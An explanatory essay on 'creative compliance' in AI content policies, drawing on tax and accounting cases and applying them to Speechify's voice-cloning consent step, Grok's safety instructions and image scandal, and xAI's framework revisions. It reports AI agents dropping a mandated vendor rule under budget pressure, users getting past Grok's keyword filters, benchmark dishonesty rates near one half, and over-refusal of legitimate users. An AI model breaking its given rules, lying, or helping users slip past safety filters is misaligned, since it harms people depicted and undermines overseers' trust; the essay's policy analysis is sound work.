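# Detecting AI Safety Policies That Comply in Letter but Defeat Their Purpose

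## What is creative compliance, and where could it occur in an AI content policy?

Creative compliance means arranging conduct to fit the words of a rule while avoiding its intended effect. Scholars of tax, accounting and corporate crime have written about it since the 1980s. AI developers now work under comparable rules about what their models may say or make, some written by legislatures and some by the developers themselves, and they could creatively comply with these rules too. Very few researchers have studied that possibility directly. The useful concepts come from the older fields, and applying them to AI relies more on analogy than on documented cases.

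Voice cloning is a simple example. A cloning service uses a short recording of a person to produce a synthetic voice that will read any text aloud, so the obvious safety rule is to require that person's consent. Speechify, a text-to-speech company in Miami, shows the user a script and asks for a recording of the person reading it. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the US consumer protection agency), the software never checks whether the recording matches the script. A user can say anything, or upload existing audio, and then tick a box declaring a right to the voice. The group reports that it cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the message of a fake robocall from the 2024 New Hampshire primary. These are allegations based on the group's own tests,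 not findings by a court or agency.

Speechify has a consent step, which is what the rule seems to call for. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six services failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning, and it urged companies to add a technical means of confirming consent. NBC Miami, reporting on the same tests, described a Descript safeguard that worked fairly well. It required anyone cloning a voice to record a specific consent statement, which is hard to fake without another cloning tool. If the later complaint is right, Speechify's script looks much like Descript's safeguard but lacks what makes it effective. Tests of the product cannot show whether anyone at Speechify intended this.

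### Four responses to a rule, and three materials

Doreen McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, describes four ways of responding to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly (committed compliance), and others complain but pay anyway (capitulative compliance). Some invent expenses or smuggle undeclared cash out of the country (non-compliance). People with enough money or expertise can also have lawyers rework the legal form of their affairs, so that they can claim to fall outside a costly rule or inside a favourable one (creative compliance).

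McBarnet researched the Australian part of the paper as a visiting fellow at the Centre for Tax System Integrity, a research unit that the Australian National University set up with the country's tax authority. The authority tried persuasion first and kept sanctions for people who still refused to comply. Creative compliance disrupts this approach because the taxpayer already claims to be complying, so the authority must contest that claim and win before it can impose sanctions.

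Creative compliance requires two conditions. The law must leave some room for argument about what it means, which it always does, and the regulated party must treat the law as "a material to be worked on" rather than a policy to carry out. McBarnet names three kinds of material that such a party looks for.

The first is gaps, which allow the argument "where does it say I can't do that?" When the UK government proposed value added tax on domestic fuel, some universities sold the boilers in their student residences to a separate company but left them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, paid the tax and reclaimed it as a commercial enterprise, then sold hot water to the university. Water was not taxed, so neither the company nor the university bore any tax.

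A regulated party can also restructure its practice to fit an exemption that the drafters wrote for somebody else. Japanese ships, for example, killed about 330 whales a year under the research exemption in the international whaling convention.

The last is precise rules, and McBarnet thinks creative compliance thrives on them. Financial firms in the UK avoided national insurance, a payroll charge, by paying bonuses in shares. The government extended the charge to any payment in a "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Firms then paid bonuses in fine wine, which employees could also sell immediately for cash but which was not traded on a recognised exchange.

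Creative compliance could also occur in a content policy. A ban on cloning "living public figures" omits private individuals and the recently dead, and an exception for satire gives users, or the company itself, a reason to label things satire. Vaguer drafting would not obviously fix this, since broad anti-avoidance rules in tax and accounting have had mixed results.

### The orphan subsidiary

McBarnet's clearest example comes from British company accounts in the 1980s, and each step in it is lawful on its face.

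Company law required a parent company to publish accounts covering its whole group, with the profits, losses, assets and debts of every subsidiary. The aim was to stop a parent from hiding bad results or heavy borrowing in a separate company that it controlled. Everything therefore depended on the word "subsidiary". Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if either of two conditions held:

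- A owned more than half of B's equity capital, or
- A controlled the composition of B's board of directors.

Suppose A wants to control B but keep B out of the group accounts. B issues two classes of share, ordinary and preference, in equal amounts. A takes the ordinary shares and A's bank takes the preference shares. A then owns exactly half of the capital, so it does not meet the ownership condition, which requires more than half.

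Next, A and the bank each appoint half of the directors. A does not control who sits on the board, so the other condition fails too.

The last step restores the control that A appeared to give up in the first two. Each director A appoints has two votes, and each director the bank appoints has one. Each side has two directors, so A's directors outvote the bank's four to two whenever they disagree. A therefore controls the board's decisions, but the statute referred only to control over who sits on the board.

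B is now what accountants called an orphan subsidiary. Suppose A's group has £200 million of equity and £100 million of debt, a debt-to-equity ratio of 50 per cent, and A wants to borrow £150 million to buy a business. If A or an ordinary subsidiary borrows the money, the group's debt rises to £250 million and the ratio to 125 per cent. If B borrows it, the published ratio stays at 50 per cent, although A directs B as it would any subsidiary. Share prices, managers' performance pay and the group's ability to borrow more depended on published figures like this ratio. McBarnet reports that household-name companies routinely used this device.

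Users of the orphan subsidiary could argue that the law required them to leave B out, not just that it allowed them to. In 1981 prosecutors had won a case against directors of Argyll, which had included in its group accounts a business it effectively controlled but had not yet fully acquired. The Department of Trade then stated that companies must keep strictly to the statutory definitions. Parliament widened the definition in 1989, but companies soon found a structure that complied with the new wording too.

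None of this made the orphan subsidiary definitely legal. McBarnet insists that creative compliance is only a claim to compliance until a court has ruled on it. The claim often succeeds because nobody contests it. A company that loses usually still escapes the penalties and stigma of fraud, because it argued openly from the law. A developer's statement that its content policy meets a legal requirement is likewise only a claim, at least until someone with authority tests it.

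### Cosmetic compliance, symbolic compliance and plain breach

The orphan subsidiary involved real transfers of shares, votes and debts, but cosmetic compliance requires much less. A company adopts policies, training or committees that look like compliance but do little to change conduct. The term comes from Kimberly Krawiec's 2003 article *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. Krawiec observes that US law reduces or removes a company's liability for wrongdoing if the company can show that it had an "effective" internal compliance system. But the outward signs of an effective system are easy to copy, and courts and regulators have trouble judging real effectiveness, particularly after the event. A firm that profits from forbidden conduct can therefore protect itself with a code of ethics and a training course. Krawiec grants that most managers are probably sincere,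 but she objects that the legal standard rewards sincere and insincere firms alike, and she cites evidence that such systems often do not deter misconduct.

Symbolic compliance is a closely related idea that also considers how those who judge compliance respond. In *Working Law*, Lauren Edelman (2016) showed that American employers responded to civil rights law by building structures that symbolised attention to it, and that courts over time deferred to those structures as evidence of compliance. The employers the law was supposed to govern thus came to shape what it required. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Krawiec's review of the book, *Let's Talk* (2019), identifies three conditions that favour it, which are ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries between the rule and the firm. In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Ari Ezra Waldman (2020) interviewed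 engineers, privacy professionals and vendors and found the same process in the technology industry, where toothless training sessions, audits and paper trails were passing for privacy protection.

Waldman wrote about privacy, but the three conditions fit AI content rules rather well. The laws are new and loosely worded, few people agree on how to measure the harm prevented, and the market for AI audits and compliance advice is growing.

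In a plain breach, by contrast, the company breaks the rule or does something other than what it told the public. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* examined more than 2,500 apps in the Spanish Google Play store after the European Court of Justice struck down the main legal arrangement for sending personal data to the United States in 2020. The apps' privacy policies diverged from the data transfers that the researchers observed. A rough test for telling plain breach from creative compliance is whether the company could still argue that it complied if every fact came out. A company using an orphan subsidiary could show a judge the share register and the voting rules and still make that argument, but an app developer whose policy misstates where the data goes could not.

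The boundaries are less firm in practice. McBarnet notes that aggressive tax planning can become fraud. The boundary between creative and cosmetic compliance is especially weak in AI, because so many rules require a safeguard without specifying a result. If the rule is "have a process for confirming consent", a hollow process satisfies its wording, so cosmetic compliance is the easiest way to comply creatively.

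### Good faith and bad faith

These distinctions all assume that a rule has a purpose separate from its wording. Zoltán Búzás, a scholar of international relations, built a typology on that assumption in *Evading international law* (2017), based on whether a state follows the letter of a treaty and whether it follows the purpose.

| | Follows the letter | Breaks the letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows the purpose** | Deep compliance | Good-faith non-compliance |
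| **Defeats the purpose** | Evasion, or bad-faith compliance | Deep violation |

His example of good-faith non-compliance is a state that intends to observe the whaling season but loses radio contact with its ships in a storm, so the crews keep hunting after the closing date. His example of bad-faith compliance is from 2001, when British officials who wanted fewer asylum claims from Czech Roma posted immigration officers at Prague airport to turn people back before they boarded. The Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside the country of their nationality. Those people had not left the Czech Republic, so on a literal reading the Convention did not cover them, and British courts repeatedly accepted that reading.

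A checker who looks only at the letter of a rule will wrongly count the storm-bound whalers as violators and the officers in Prague as law-abiding. Búzás calls evasion a false positive for this reason. In an AI company, the counterpart of the storm might be a carefully built filter that misses a new kind of request. The counterpart of Prague would be a filter that someone designed to let a profitable kind of request through. An outside observer could see identical outputs from both filters.

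Búzás defines evasion as intentional, meaning the evader knows that the conduct fits the letter of a rule but not its purpose. He adds that evasion is most likely where the gap between letter and purpose is large and the party has the legal resources to exploit it. Large AI developers have those resources.

The term "creative compliance" avoids the confusion around "evasion", which Búzás uses for arguably legal conduct but tax lawyers use for illegal conduct. Tax lawyers call the legal kind "avoidance".

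### The layers of a content policy

McBarnet's companies had one text to work on, a statute. An AI developer's content policy, meaning the rules on what a model may say or make together with the means of enforcing them, consists of several parts, and different people write them. Each part can draw its own line, the boundary between what the model may produce and what it must refuse. Arrangements differ between companies, but the usual parts are these:

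| Layer | What it contains | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Published usage policy | The public list of things users may not do with the model | Everyone |
| Internal standards | Detailed instructions, often with worked examples, for the staff and contractors who rate answers, write training examples or review complaints | The company and its contractors |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message | The company, and outsiders if someone publishes or leaks the text |
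| Trained behaviour | The habits of answering and refusing that training leaves in the model | Anyone can sample it by asking questions, but nobody can read it off as a text |
| Filters | Separate programs that score a request or an answer and block it above a set level | The company; outsiders notice only the blocks |
| Age checks | Means of deciding whether a user is an adult, from a typed date of birth to an identity document | Users see the check but not how often it errs |
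| Enforcement | Warnings, suspensions and reports to the authorities, and the staff who handle them | Mostly the company |

Suppose a developer promises that its voice model will not imitate real people without their consent. The published policy repeats the promise word for word, but under the developer's internal standards, reviewers record a violation only if the user has admitted that the person imitated did not consent. Hardly any user will admit that. The public text is sound, but the internal definition of a violation, which few outsiders will ever see, defeats its purpose.

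The company's other safeguards then rely on that definition. Contractors apply it when they produce training examples, so the model learns to refuse the few users who confess and to help the rest. Engineers build the filter from the same examples, and the enforcement team counts violations by the same standard and reports few. An auditor who checks each layer against the internal standards will find that they all agree. This is probably the most worrying pattern, because a company normally stacks safeguards so that one catches what another misses, and safeguards based on the same definition will miss the same cases.

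A policy's purpose can also be defeated in its implementation. The system prompt might contain the prohibition but also an instruction to assume consent whenever the user does not mention it. The filter's effect depends on its threshold, the degree of certainty at which it acts. Suppose it scores each recording from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to a known person's voice. With a threshold of 0.6, it would stop many unauthorised clones but also block some customers who merely sound like somebody famous. At 0.99 it would stop almost nothing. At either setting, the developer could truthfully announce that it runs a filter against impersonation. A developer might choose a high threshold in good faith, to avoid wrongly blocking people, but the public cannot tell from the announcement which setting it chose.

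Age checks and enforcement have the same weakness. A service can count a typed date of birth as an age check, even though users can enter any date. Suspending an account penalizes a user only if they can't quickly open another, and the Consumer Federation of America alleges that Speechify requires only an email address to sign up.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) provides some experimental evidence of how far two of these layers can diverge without anyone planning it. Researchers gave AI agents a system prompt saying that state environmental regulation required certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. On a routine order, the agent recommended a certified vendor. When a manager with a tight budget asked it to put savings first, the agent dropped the rule. Someone who read only the system prompt would have found the rule there, correctly worded. The agents had rarely overlooked it,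 since their stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96 per cent of more than 6,000 violations across twelve models. Most models complied fully with a strictly worded rule when no other incentive was present, but adding information about the penalty for a breach substantially lowered compliance in every model.

Those experiments show that the text of one layer is poor evidence of what another layer will do. They are not evidence of creative compliance, because they concerned procurement and no designer was trying to defeat the rule. But a developer that wants a rule on paper and the old behaviour in practice may be able to get both without sabotage, by writing the rule into the system prompt and never testing it under pressure.

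### An outside law or the company's own promise

A content policy can escape two kinds of obligation: laws written by others and promises the company made to the public.

The nearest study of the first case is *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), which examines the EU AI Act for opportunities for "avoision", conduct on the border between avoidance and evasion. The paper includes only strategies that comply with the letter of the Act, run against its intent and make economic sense. Compliance can cost up to €400,000 by the estimates it cites, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue, so a firm has reason to satisfy the Act's wording and to do it cheaply.

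The strategies Yew and colleagues describe fall into three groups. A firm can try to leave the Act's scope, for instance by placing a human reviewer over an AI system and arguing that the system no longer has any autonomy. People tend to over-rely on AI advice, so the reviewer may change the legal position without reducing the harm. A firm can also claim an exemption, by describing commercial work as research or by releasing a model as "open source" while withholding what others would need to use it. Or it can aim for a less strictly regulated category, for instance by marketing a product for schools, which would count as high-risk, as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. Scope, exemptions and categories match McBarnet's gaps, exemptions and precise rules fairly well, although Yew and colleagues do not draw that comparison. They acknowledge that most of the list is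 hypothesis, with little documented conduct so far. Their scheme also concerns the classification of AI systems, so applying it to rules on what a model may say takes a further step.

A developer that writes its own usage policy can put a gap in it, or revise it after the company's conduct has changed, whereas a tax planner has to find a gap in a text that Parliament wrote. The policy's purpose is also harder to establish. Treaties have preambles and EU laws have recitals that state their aims, but the aim of a corporate promise has to be inferred from the company's other statements and from what an ordinary user would take the promise to mean. The legal test differs too. In the United States, a misleading promise about safety falls mainly under consumer protection law, where the test is whether the company deceived people, so a company that promised nothing is less exposed to liability under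 that law.

The Speechify complaint makes both kinds of claim. It alleges deception, on the theory that asking users to read a script leads people to assume the company checks whose voice it is cloning. It also alleges violations of state laws against AI impersonation, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Speechify could weaken the deception claim for the future by deleting the script prompt, but that would make voices even easier to clone and would not affect the Tennessee claim.

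## How can a content policy satisfy a rule and still let the harm through?

Speechify's unchecked consent script is one of several ways a policy can satisfy a rule and still let the harm through. A developer can also ban only requests that show "clear" intent, define what it forbids narrowly, or exempt fiction and anything with a disclaimer. It can act only when it is very certain, set an age limit without checking ages, or reserve the right to suspend a commitment. These six practices are all common and have legitimate uses, so finding one proves little by itself. xAI's chatbot Grok provides public examples of most of them.

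### Bans that require clear intent

A rule against helping criminals doesn't specify how a model should recognise them. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) says the model should refuse requests that show "a clear intent to violate the law", but should not refuse too many that are merely sensitive or controversial.

A company with this policy can truthfully report that its model refuses criminal requests, but the model will help anyone who asks for the same thing without giving a reason. The policy also suits some harms much better than others. The danger of a question about poisons depends a great deal on what the user plans to do. But a sexual image of a real woman made without her consent hurts her about as much if the user meant it as a joke, so for such images the user's intent is mostly the wrong thing to test.

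A policy can legitimately require clear harmful intent before a model refuses, because people often ask about terrible things for good reasons. A nurse may want to know what dose of a drug would kill, and a novelist may want to know how a poisoner would avoid suspicion. Neither wants to have to justify the question. A model that refuses at any hint of danger will turn away many such people for each offender it stops.

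The policy's wording also affects the company's own test results. xAI measured refusals on several thousand internal prompts that violated its safety policy, and Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 per cent of them. That set would not include harmful requests that the policy doesn't count as violations, so Grok could answer all of those without worsening its score.

### Grok's safety instructions

xAI publishes prompts for Grok on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A user of the site, pre63 (2025), in *Safety Instructions*, posted a copy of the safety instructions for Grok 4, last active on 9 December 2025. That date belongs to the copy. In autumn 2025 the GitHub page of xAI gave 2 September as the latest update to its Grok prompts, but this does not date the safety file either. The copy is therefore decent evidence of the wording in circulation shortly before the image scandal, and weaker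 evidence of what xAI was running on any particular day.

The instructions ban child sexual abuse material, "including any fictional depictions", along with trafficking, sextortion and advice on soliciting children. This list is strict, but the ban covers queries that "clearly intend" those activities, and other lines affect what counts as clear. The model should "assume good intent" and avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence. For example, the instructions state that the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage.

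That statement is literally true. People often call adult women girls, and a model that assumed the word meant a child would refuse many harmless requests. "Teenage" is harder to defend, since five of the seven teenage years fall before 18. The larger problem is that the instructions don't specify what the model should do when an age is unclear. It could ask, or it could refuse anything sexual until the user clarified the age. Without such an instruction, the presumption of good intent and the requirement of clear intent will tend to lead the model to answer.

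The list of disallowed activities also omits sexual images of adults who have not consented, although it covers weapons, drugs, hacking, fraud and several offences against children. The instructions then tell the model, "Do not enforce additional content policies." xAI's published Acceptable Use Policy, however, prohibited depicting people "in a pornographic manner". If the copy is accurate, the instructions left out a ban that was in the public policy and discouraged the model from adding it.

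In addition to these instructions, xAI ran separate filters on users' requests that covered several topics, including child sexual abuse material, according to the November model card.

### The image scandal of December 2025 and January 2026

The fullest official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which applies Canada's private-sector privacy law. Since about April 2025, users of X, a social network in the same group as xAI, had been able to ask the @Grok account to edit images. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added a button for editing images on X, including other people's. Within days, users were producing large numbers of sexualised images of real women and of children, and @Grok posted its results publicly. X Corp. started its crisis protocol on 28 December.

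Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to data from an analytics company. The reporters used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

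The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got a higher figure from a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, about 65 per cent, as sexualised. Applying that share to a total of roughly 4.6 million images gives about 3 million. The group's definition was broader than the newspaper's subject, since it included men and children and counted underwear and swimwear as revealing clothing. The group did not measure consent.

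Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds an unmeasured error. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 2 per cent of its sample of over 20,000 images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is about four times the campaign group's share, but AI Forensics counted every image of a young person, whether sexual or not. The Privacy Commissioner took no position on the exact volume.

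xAI's first answer to journalists, as reported in the Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026), was the phrase "legacy media lies". It later gave the Canadian regulator a fuller defence. "Adversarial users" had got round its safeguards with innocent-sounding words, it had never intended Grok to make such images, and users bore primary responsibility for what they generated. The Privacy Commissioner rejected the last point because the companies had built, hosted and offered the tool. X Corp. also reported that its measures had cut violations by about half. The Commissioner replied that it was unclear what total had been halved.

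No public evidence shows that the wording of the safety instructions caused these images. Most of the people depicted were adult women, so the line about "teenage" and "girl" did not apply to them, and nobody outside the company knows which instructions applied to each image request. The regulator's findings point more directly to the filters. xAI told the regulator that the filters included classifiers checking for specific words such as "child". Users can avoid such words, and by June 2026 xAI was testing a system that considers the context of a request.

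### Narrow definitions

X's January fix also left gaps. DW reported that on 14 January X announced it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" for all users, including paying ones. A related block on generating such images applied only in places where they were illegal. The announcement matched the public complaint almost word for word, and X could check its own compliance with it.

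A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for the garment X had named but still made similar images with other revealing clothes. They also reported that the restrictions did not extend to Grok's separate app and website. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had applied its preventive measures to both on 14 January. Both accounts could be true if the measures existed but worked badly.

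Some images continued to appear on X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. In 50,041 of them, Grok had made an image that the researchers could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to ask for an intimate image of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05 per cent of the 50,041. The share is 2.94 per cent without the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

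Comparing these percentages with the 41 or 65 per cent from January wouldn't show how much the repair achieved, because Fontana and colleagues counted explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, while the earlier studies counted images. AI Forensics' samples allow a fairer comparison. The share showing people in minimal clothing fell from 53 per cent around the new year to about 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. X's first restrictions, which included limiting the feature to paying users on 8 January, therefore probably had a considerable effect.

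A narrow definition also has a legitimate use, because people disagree about how to apply broad ones. Three of the researchers independently labelled the same 200 conversations and agreed substantially but not fully. They differed, for example, on whether an image was intimate at all. Moderators handling thousands of cases would disagree more, and a ban on anything "sexualised" would also cover swimwear advertisements and plenty of art. A rule that names a specific garment is clear to everyone, but users can then see which garment to avoid naming.

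### Fiction and disclaimers

Grok's instructions tell the model to answer queries without clear bad intent, "such as hypothetical stories". They also remove all restrictions on dark or violent themes in fictional sexual content about adults. Crime novels and war films need an exemption of this kind, and a model that could not write a convincing villain would be of little use to many writers.

Whether the exemption for fiction is safe depends on whether the fictional frame removes the harm. A murder in a story kills nobody, but working instructions for a weapon are just as usable when a character recites them. Exempting those instructions lets the model supply them while complying with the ban on giving them. Grok's ban on child abuse material avoids this problem by covering fiction too. However, the model still has to decide whether a character is a child, and the presumption about ambiguous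 words also applies to that decision.

A disclaimer such as "AI-generated" or "parody" can also satisfy a rule against deceiving the audience, and it may be enough where deception is the only harm. But it does very little for the person shown in a sexual deepfake, who is humiliated even if every viewer knows the image is fake. Speechify's tick box is a disclaimer by the user instead of the company, and it does as little for the person whose voice the user clones.

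xAI (2025) included a less obvious exemption in the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework it updated on 30 December, its plan for handling severe risks. The company may let a model answer dangerous requests if the information is already easily available, for instance through an internet search. The usual argument for this is that repeating public facts gives an attacker no real help. But gathering scattered public facts and putting them in order can be most of the work, and an AI model does that very well.

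### High thresholds of certainty

In the best-known example of a high threshold, Meta banned advertisers only when its automated systems were at least 95 per cent certain that they were committing fraud, according to internal documents reported by Reuters in November 2025. When Meta suspected an advertiser but was less certain, it charged higher rates as a deterrent. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view that distorted the company's approach. He said Meta fought fraud aggressively and had cut user reports of scam ads by 58 per cent in 18 months.

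A threshold like this satisfies a rule that the company must remove fraudsters, because it removes some. But it doesn't remove advertisers scored as 90 per cent likely to be fraudsters. If the scores are accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers with that score are committing fraud, and all 100 keep their accounts.

The number also implies something about costs. Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, *H* the harm of leaving a fraudster alone and *F* the harm of banning an honest business. Banning makes sense when the expected harm of inaction exceeds the expected harm of a mistake:

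*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

A threshold of 0.95 is right only if *F* is 19 times *H*, meaning that wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster continue. This overstates Meta's position somewhat, because the higher rates gave it a response between banning and doing nothing. Still, a company could reach such a number without malice by counting only its own costs, since a wrongful ban loses it a paying customer, while the victims of a fraud bear most of the loss.

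A similar calculation applies to a chatbot. Suppose it receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Under a stated-intent rule, it refuses only users who declare a bad purpose. Assume this stops 50 harmful requests and no harmless ones. Under a context rule, the chatbot considers the whole conversation and any attached picture. It then stops 700 harmful requests but also wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the 99,000 harmless ones.

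| | Stated-intent rule | Context rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 50 | 700 |
| Harmful requests answered | 950 | 300 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0 | 1,980 |
| Share of refusals that were correct | 100% | 26% |

Developers who say they face a trade-off are right. The context rule stops 650 more harmful requests than the stated-intent rule, but it also refuses 1,980 more harmless ones, about three for each extra harmful request it stops. Preventing a sexual image of a child is well worth disappointing three users. If the harm is a mildly offensive joke, the stated-intent rule is probably better.

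The answer also depends on how rare the harm is. If 100 of the 100,000 requests were harmful and both rules kept the same rates, the context rule would stop 65 more harmful requests and wrongly refuse 1,998 people, about 31 for each extra harmful request stopped. A good-faith developer could therefore use a context rule for image editing and a stated-intent rule for history questions.

But the figures that companies like to publish make the weaker rule look better. A developer using it could truthfully announce that every refusal was correct. A developer using the other rule would have to admit that about three refusals in four were mistakes, even though it let through less than a third as many harmful requests. Developers also have options besides these two rules. A model can ask a question before refusing, or decline to edit a stranger's photograph and offer to draw an invented person instead,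 and both make a false alarm less of a problem for the user.

### Age limits that nobody checks

An age limit in the terms of service satisfies a rule that a product must be for adults, or for people over 13, but without an age check it keeps out only children who are honest about their age. Common Sense Media (2026), a US group that reviews media for families, judged Grok unsafe for teenagers, partly because it was poor at identifying users under 18. The line "treat users as adults" in Grok's safety instructions was mainly a warning against lecturing people, but without a working age check it applied to children as well.

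US law gives companies some reason not to find out how old their users are. The main federal law on children's privacy covers a general-audience service only if the company running it actually knows that a user is under 13.

People can reasonably object to age checks. Identity documents are sensitive, criminals steal databases of them, and some adults have none. Software that estimates age from a face makes most of the mistakes that matter near the age limit, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old look alike. A developer worried about privacy might decide in good faith to check ages only for the riskiest features. A developer that already estimates its users' ages for advertising would find it harder to justify not using those estimates for safety.

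### Clauses that suspend a commitment

Safety frameworks often include escape clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy for testing dangerous capabilities and requiring safeguards, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do this, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

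xAI wrote a looser clause in December 2025, under which the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. Its example is reasonable: a model with dangerous hacking skills might be worth giving to trusted defenders. But the clause isn't confined to that example, and xAI does the weighing. A framework with such a clause satisfies a demand for published commitments and still permits a release that fails the tests. The honest reason for having one is that nobody can foresee every situation, and a promise with no exceptions may force a company into a bad decision.

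A company can also set a commitment so low that it will never need to suspend it. The same framework required a dishonesty rate below 0.5 on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The November model card had already reported rates of 0.46 and 0.49 for the two versions of Grok 4.1. A limit that permits lying in almost half of the test cases constrains little, though nothing shows that xAI chose it to fit those results.

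xAI published a new version of the framework on 30 June 2026. Several passages changed in ways that matter here:

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic refusal policy | Decline requests with "clear intent to engage in criminal activity" that risks severe harm to others | Decline requests with "clear intent to engage in criminal or dual-use activity" |
| What triggers heightened safeguards | Prompts that pose "a foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of mass violence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or major cyber attacks | Prompts that "demonstrate intent to engage in" developing, using or spreading weapons of mass destruction |
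| Numerical limits for release | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries; dishonesty below 1 in 2 | None in the text |
| Condition for release | Benefits may outweigh the risk on a benchmark | Systemic risks must be "acceptable", as xAI determines |

The basic refusal policy looks broader in June. xAI (2026) dropped the condition of severe harm and added "dual-use activity", meaning work with both peaceful and harmful applications. The new wording would bar much ordinary chemistry if taken literally, so the company presumably applies it more loosely.

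The trigger for heightened safeguards moved the other way, from foreseeable risk in the December text to demonstrated intent in the main sentence of the June text. If somebody asks for hazardous technical steps without giving a reason, the request might well have met the December test, but it fails the June one because the user has not demonstrated intent. The shift is only partial, since an example later in the same June paragraph still covers requests for help making common chemical warfare agents, apparently whatever the user's purpose.

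The new framework is more thorough in other respects. It follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires a full risk assessment at least once a year and covers cyber attacks in a separate section. xAI may also keep its numerical limits in another document. Neither version is mainly about sexual images. Even so, xAI kept its preference for clear intent after January, since its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, describes the refusal policy in nearly the same words as the November card.

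### Reading a policy for what it requires

Comparing versions like this is a simple form of close reading. Sam Coggins, Alexander Saeri, Katherine Daniell and colleagues used a more systematic form, borrowed from affordance theory, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework Does Not Guarantee Any AI Risk Mitigation Practices* (2025). Affordance theory studies what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for its users. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, and a locked gate prevents entry.

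In this method, the analyst asks whether each provision of a policy demands, requests, encourages, discourages, allows or refuses an action. The difference between a demand and a request matters most, because a company can decline a request and still comply with its policy. Coggins and colleagues also compared OpenAI's framework with a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT, to see which risks it calls for OpenAI to evaluate.

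They found that OpenAI's framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of the catalogued risks. It encourages releasing systems with "medium" capability to enable severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also allows the chief executive to release more dangerous systems.

The finding about coverage is the weakest of these. OpenAI wrote the framework for catastrophic risks, so it would naturally omit most of a general catalogue of risks, and other policies may cover the rest. The finding about discretion is harder to rebut, because it concerns the risks the framework does address. The study is a proof of concept on a single document, and sorting provisions into demands and requests takes judgement, so a second team might sort some differently.

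The same questions work on xAI's frameworks. In December xAI wrote that it "utilizes" public benchmarks to measure dangerous capabilities. In June it changed this to "may utilize", so the sentence now permits the testing instead of describing it as xAI's practice. xAI also added "as appropriate" to the list of safeguards it builds into its models. If an auditor found that xAI had stopped testing, they could no longer point to a sentence it had broken. A lawyer might have added these phrases out of habit, though, and xAI may be testing its models exactly as before.

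This kind of reading takes little effort and requires no access to the company. Before the scandal, anybody with a copy of Grok's safety instructions could have noticed that the list of disallowed activities left out sexual images of non-consenting adults. Outsiders couldn't have checked the filters this way. xAI mentioned them in its November model card, but their reliance on words such as "child" became public only through the Canadian investigation.

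## What separates a good-faith line from one placed for deniability?

Grok's safety instructions omit sexual images of non-consenting adults, and we can't tell why from the text alone. The people who wrote the list may have been thinking about weapons and child abuse and not thought of such images. Or someone may have noticed the omission and kept it because the images would be popular.

People draw a line in good faith when they believe it serves the rule's purpose with acceptable downsides, even if it later fails. A company draws a line for deniability so that it can claim a safeguard while continuing the profitable or convenient conduct. The difference is people's reasons at the time, which outsiders have to infer from records and conduct. Many bad lines result from carelessness instead. A team that never considered an obvious misuse may deserve a fine, but it did not place its line for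 deniability.

### What a loose or strict line proves

A loose line is poor evidence of bad faith, because refusing too much also harms people. A woman who wants help writing a statement about an assault needs a model that will write about sexual violence. A model trained to avoid the subject will refuse her, and newspapers will probably never report the refusal.

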